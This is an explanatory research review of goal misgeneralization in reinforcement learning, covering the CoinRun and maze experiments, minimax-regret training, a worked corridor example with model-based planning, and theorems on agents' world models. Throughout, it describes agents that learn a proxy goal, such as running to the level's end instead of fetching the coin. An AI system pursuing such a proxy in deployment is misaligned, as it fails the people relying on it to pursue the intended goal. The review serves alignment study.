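*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of agents learning the wrong goal. The best known uses CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts on the left of a generated level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The researchers trained a model-free agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then tested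 it on new levels with the coin placed at random. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, so an agent can collect the coin in almost 60% of levels while being completely indifferent to it.

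Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Moving it in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it in more levels helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere. The training data evidently don't have to cover every position, as long as the coin isn't always in the same place. But a little variation is not always enough. In a maze where the reward was cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese was placed across quite a large region in training.

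Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by estimating whether a path came from an agent heading for some goal or from a simple device reacting to whatever lay in front of it. They tested this on paths constructed for a 20-by-20 grid. The estimated probability that an agent had produced the path was 0.9999 when the path led to the goal's old position and 0.07 when it was mostly random. The method needs a list of possible goals, so it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

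When several goals match the training reward, it is hard to predict which one an agent will learn. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line was tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour, 96 of them on two different objects in succession, and then had the agents choose between pairs of objects. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the choices were fairly consistent. Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on the second, so later training on the right goal may not remove an earlier wrong one.

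A single agent can learn two different wrong goals. PPO, like SAC, trains an actor and a critic. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. Planners such as MuZero also rely on a learned policy and a learned value function, so they could inherit either mistake.

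### Levels that tell two goals apart

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) classify levels to determine how often training must separate the true goal from the proxy, a goal that merely coincides with it. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, as in CoinRun with the coin at the end. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best true return.

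Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing while the rest are non-distinguishing. After training, the distribution of levels shifts and that share rises to β. The first theorem covers training that stops once a policy's average return is within ε of the best. If α is at most ε, some policy meets that standard and is optimal for the proxy, but loses more than β × C of the true return after the shift.

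For example, if α is 1%, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 of the average training return. If every later level is distinguishing and C is 0.5, the policy then loses more than 0.5. The theorem establishes only that training can end with such a policy. The likelihood of this depends on which goals the network learns most easily.

The second theorem concerns minimax regret, the objective behind WAKER. If the policy can observe which level it is in, one policy can be optimal in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels it meets later. When the agent can't tell the levels apart, there may be no policy that is optimal in all of them, and the guarantee weakens. Like WAKER's bound, the theorem covers only the levels in the designer's set.

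The experiments used three grid worlds in which a mouse moves through a maze:

- **Cheese in the Corner.** The true goal is the cheese and the proxy is the top left corner, where the cheese usually lies.
- **Cheese on a Dish.** The cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is the dish.
- **Keys and Chests.** The mouse earns a reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. The proxy also values collecting keys, which does little harm when there are 3 keys and 10 chests but wastes time when there are 10 keys and 3 chests.

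All the agents learned with PPO, without a world model, and differed only in how their training levels were chosen. Domain randomisation drew levels from a fixed mixture. Robust prioritised level replay (PLR) stored levels with high regret and replayed them. ACCEL did the same and also made small random edits to the stored levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated regret as the best return ever achieved on a level minus the current policy's average return on it. For comparison, they also calculated regret using the true best return, found by solving each maze.

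They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten:

| Environment | Domain randomisation | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Needed about 10% | All succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Needed about 1% | Succeeded at some lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | Needed about 10% | Succeeded at lower shares with the true best return, but ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation |

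When regret was calculated from the true best return, ACCEL learned the right goal in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. Even one in 100,000 was enough, because the method kept finding such levels and training on them more often. ACCEL may have failed with estimated regret in Keys and Chests because an agent rarely achieves a high return by chance when there are only three chests. The best return on record is then too low, so the level appears to leave little room for improvement.

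These thresholds partly reflect how the researchers built the tests. In Cheese on a Dish, for instance, they gave the dish six input channels and the cheese one, to encourage the agent to learn the proxy.

Replay can't find distinguishing levels if training contains none. Agents trained with ACCEL could still learn the right goal when the researchers let its edits move the cheese. This worked because the simulator still gave the true reward in the edited levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their approach assumes a reliable reward there. They mention world models as one possible source of training levels, but an agent's own world model may have learned the wrong reward.

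### Two reward rules in one corridor

An agent starts in square 4 of a corridor of seven squares, numbered from the left, and can move left or right. In every training episode, a coin is in square 7, and reaching it earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent observes its own square and the coin's. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

With a world model and a strong exploration bonus, this agent will soon try both moves in squares 1 to 6, and it can learn the dynamics perfectly: each move shifts it by one square, the left wall stops it, and the coin stays where it is. But two reward rules fit all its records. The coin rule predicts a reward for entering the coin's square, and the end rule predicts one for entering square 7.

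Then someone puts the coin in square 2. This is an environment shift, since the layout has changed and the true reward rule has not. An agent that plans at the moment of action compares two plans:

| Plan | Return under the coin rule | Return under the end rule | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves left | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Three moves right | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |

With the end rule, the agent goes right and its regret is 0.9. It correctly predicts that it will stand in square 7 while the coin is still in square 2, and it counts that as success. Searching further ahead or improving the dynamics model would not change its decision.

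More exploration during training would not have helped either. A state here consists of the agent's square and the coin's square, and no action moves the coin. The density ratio for a policy that fetches the coin from square 2 is therefore infinite on every step.

Exploration can help when a level contains evidence about the right goal but a reward-seeking agent has no reason to look for it. Suppose every training level has a second coin in square 1, and the agent starts in square 5. The coin in square 7 is two moves away and the other is four, so going right is best under both rules. This level does not distinguish the goals by Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition. But an agent with an exploration bonus that walks to square 1 will receive a reward that the end rule did not predict, and its reward predictor can learn from the error, though the rule "reach either end" would still fit. An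 agent without the bonus might never go there, just as plain Dyna-Q never found the shortcut.

Imagined experience is less useful here than in the two-wall maze. The agent could imagine a coin in square 2, but its reward predictor would have to score the result. If that predictor has learned the end rule, training in imagination only reinforces the wrong goal.

Several reward predictors might disagree about the imagined coin, which would reveal the ambiguity. The agent could then ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies this option in CoinRun with an agent that can consult an expert. But if all the predictors had learned the end rule, they would agree, and the agent would have no signal to ask for help.

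A designer could instead write the true reward rule into the planner. If the dynamics are accurate, an agent that searches far enough ahead will then go left. A policy trained in advance may still fail, because "always move right" earns the best possible return in every rollout that starts with the coin in square 7.

Planning can also correct for a critic that has learned the wrong goal. Suppose the reward predictor has learned the coin rule but the critic ignores the coin, as it did in CoinRun. The critic still gives squares 5 and 3 their training values, 0.9 and 0.9³ (about 0.73). If the agent searches one move ahead, it goes right, because right is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and left is worth 0.66. If it searches two moves ahead, it goes left, because it finds the coin there, worth 0.9. Two moves right lead to square 6, which the critic values at 1, or 0.81 after discounting. This correction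 requires a correct reward predictor and a search that reaches the coin.

MuZero might have a further problem in the corridor, because its hidden state could omit the position of a coin that never moves. No amount of search would then recover the position.

### What a capable agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if its designers never gave it one. The agent receives a goal as input, which is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

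Suppose that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to s′. For any n above 1, someone who knows only the agent's policy can then calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 51, the error is at most about 0.105. When n is 5,001, the error is at most about 0.011, so accuracy improves as the agent masters longer tasks.

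In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. For example, to find out how often "up" works on a slippery floor, one could have the agent choose between succeeding at most k times in a series of tries and succeeding more than k times. A competent agent pursues the more likely outcome, so one can infer the probability from the value of k at which it switches goals.

The theorem assumes a deterministic policy and a finite, fully observed environment with fixed dynamics, in which the agent can reach any state from any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe everything. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception, since Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything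 about the transition probabilities.

Experiments support the connection between an agent's competence and its knowledge of the environment. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered more accurate models from agents that could handle deeper goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracts models from action-values instead. For a simulated arm trained on only four goals, the rank correlation between the agent's return and the extracted model's error was −0.98.

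None of this determines which goal an agent will pursue. Richens and colleagues relate the dynamics, the goal and the policy. Planning derives a policy from the dynamics and the goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the policy and the dynamics, and their own method derives the dynamics from the policy and the goal. Each calculation needs two of the three, so the dynamics alone determine neither the goal nor the policy. In the corridor, two agents with identical, perfect dynamics models walk in opposite directions.

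An agent can achieve every goal it could be given in training and still misunderstand the instruction "enter the coin's square" after the coin has moved. The theorem does not rule this out, because the corridor violates one of its assumptions. No sequence of actions leads from a state with the coin in square 7 to one with the coin in square 2. The CoinRun agent has even less information about its goal, since nobody tells it the goal and it has to infer one from rewards.

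### The missing comparison

A search of research preprints found no experiment that directly compares model-based and model-free agents on goal misgeneralisation. The Procgen results for MuZero do not provide this comparison, because standard CoinRun places the coin at the right end of both training and test levels. An agent that only runs right can therefore do just as well as one that looks for the coin.

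The closest work on planning is *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies agents that propose intermediate targets and plan how to reach them. It argues that these agents can avoid some wrong goals if a separate estimator evaluates each target and rejects the bad ones. The estimator would itself have to judge unfamiliar situations correctly.

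Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested trained agents on simplified Atari games. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Agents that had learned to judge the ball's position from the opponent's paddle then missed the ball. Every algorithm tested performed worse across the modified games, but none of the listed agents planned with a learned world model. An agent that misses the ball has also lost some competence, so this failure is related to learning the wrong goal but not clearly an example of it.

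A world model can learn the same coincidence. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) fitted simple equations to about 8,000 steps of human play in Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, and their method produced the rule that the paddle's speed equals the ball's, because that rule is simpler than the true one and almost always fits. They suggest changing the ball's speed to see whether the paddle's movement changes with it, though a player inside the game has fewer ways to run such a test.

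A direct comparison would train both kinds of agent on the same CoinRun levels, with the coin moved in 0% to 2% of them, and test both with the coin in random places. One planner would learn to predict the reward, and another would be given the true reward rule. If only the second fetched the coin, the problem would be the learned reward predictor. If both ran past it, the cause would more likely be the policy, the critic or a search that was too short. The comparison would also need to record which states each agent visited in training, since a planner could learn the right goal just because it saw more informative situations.
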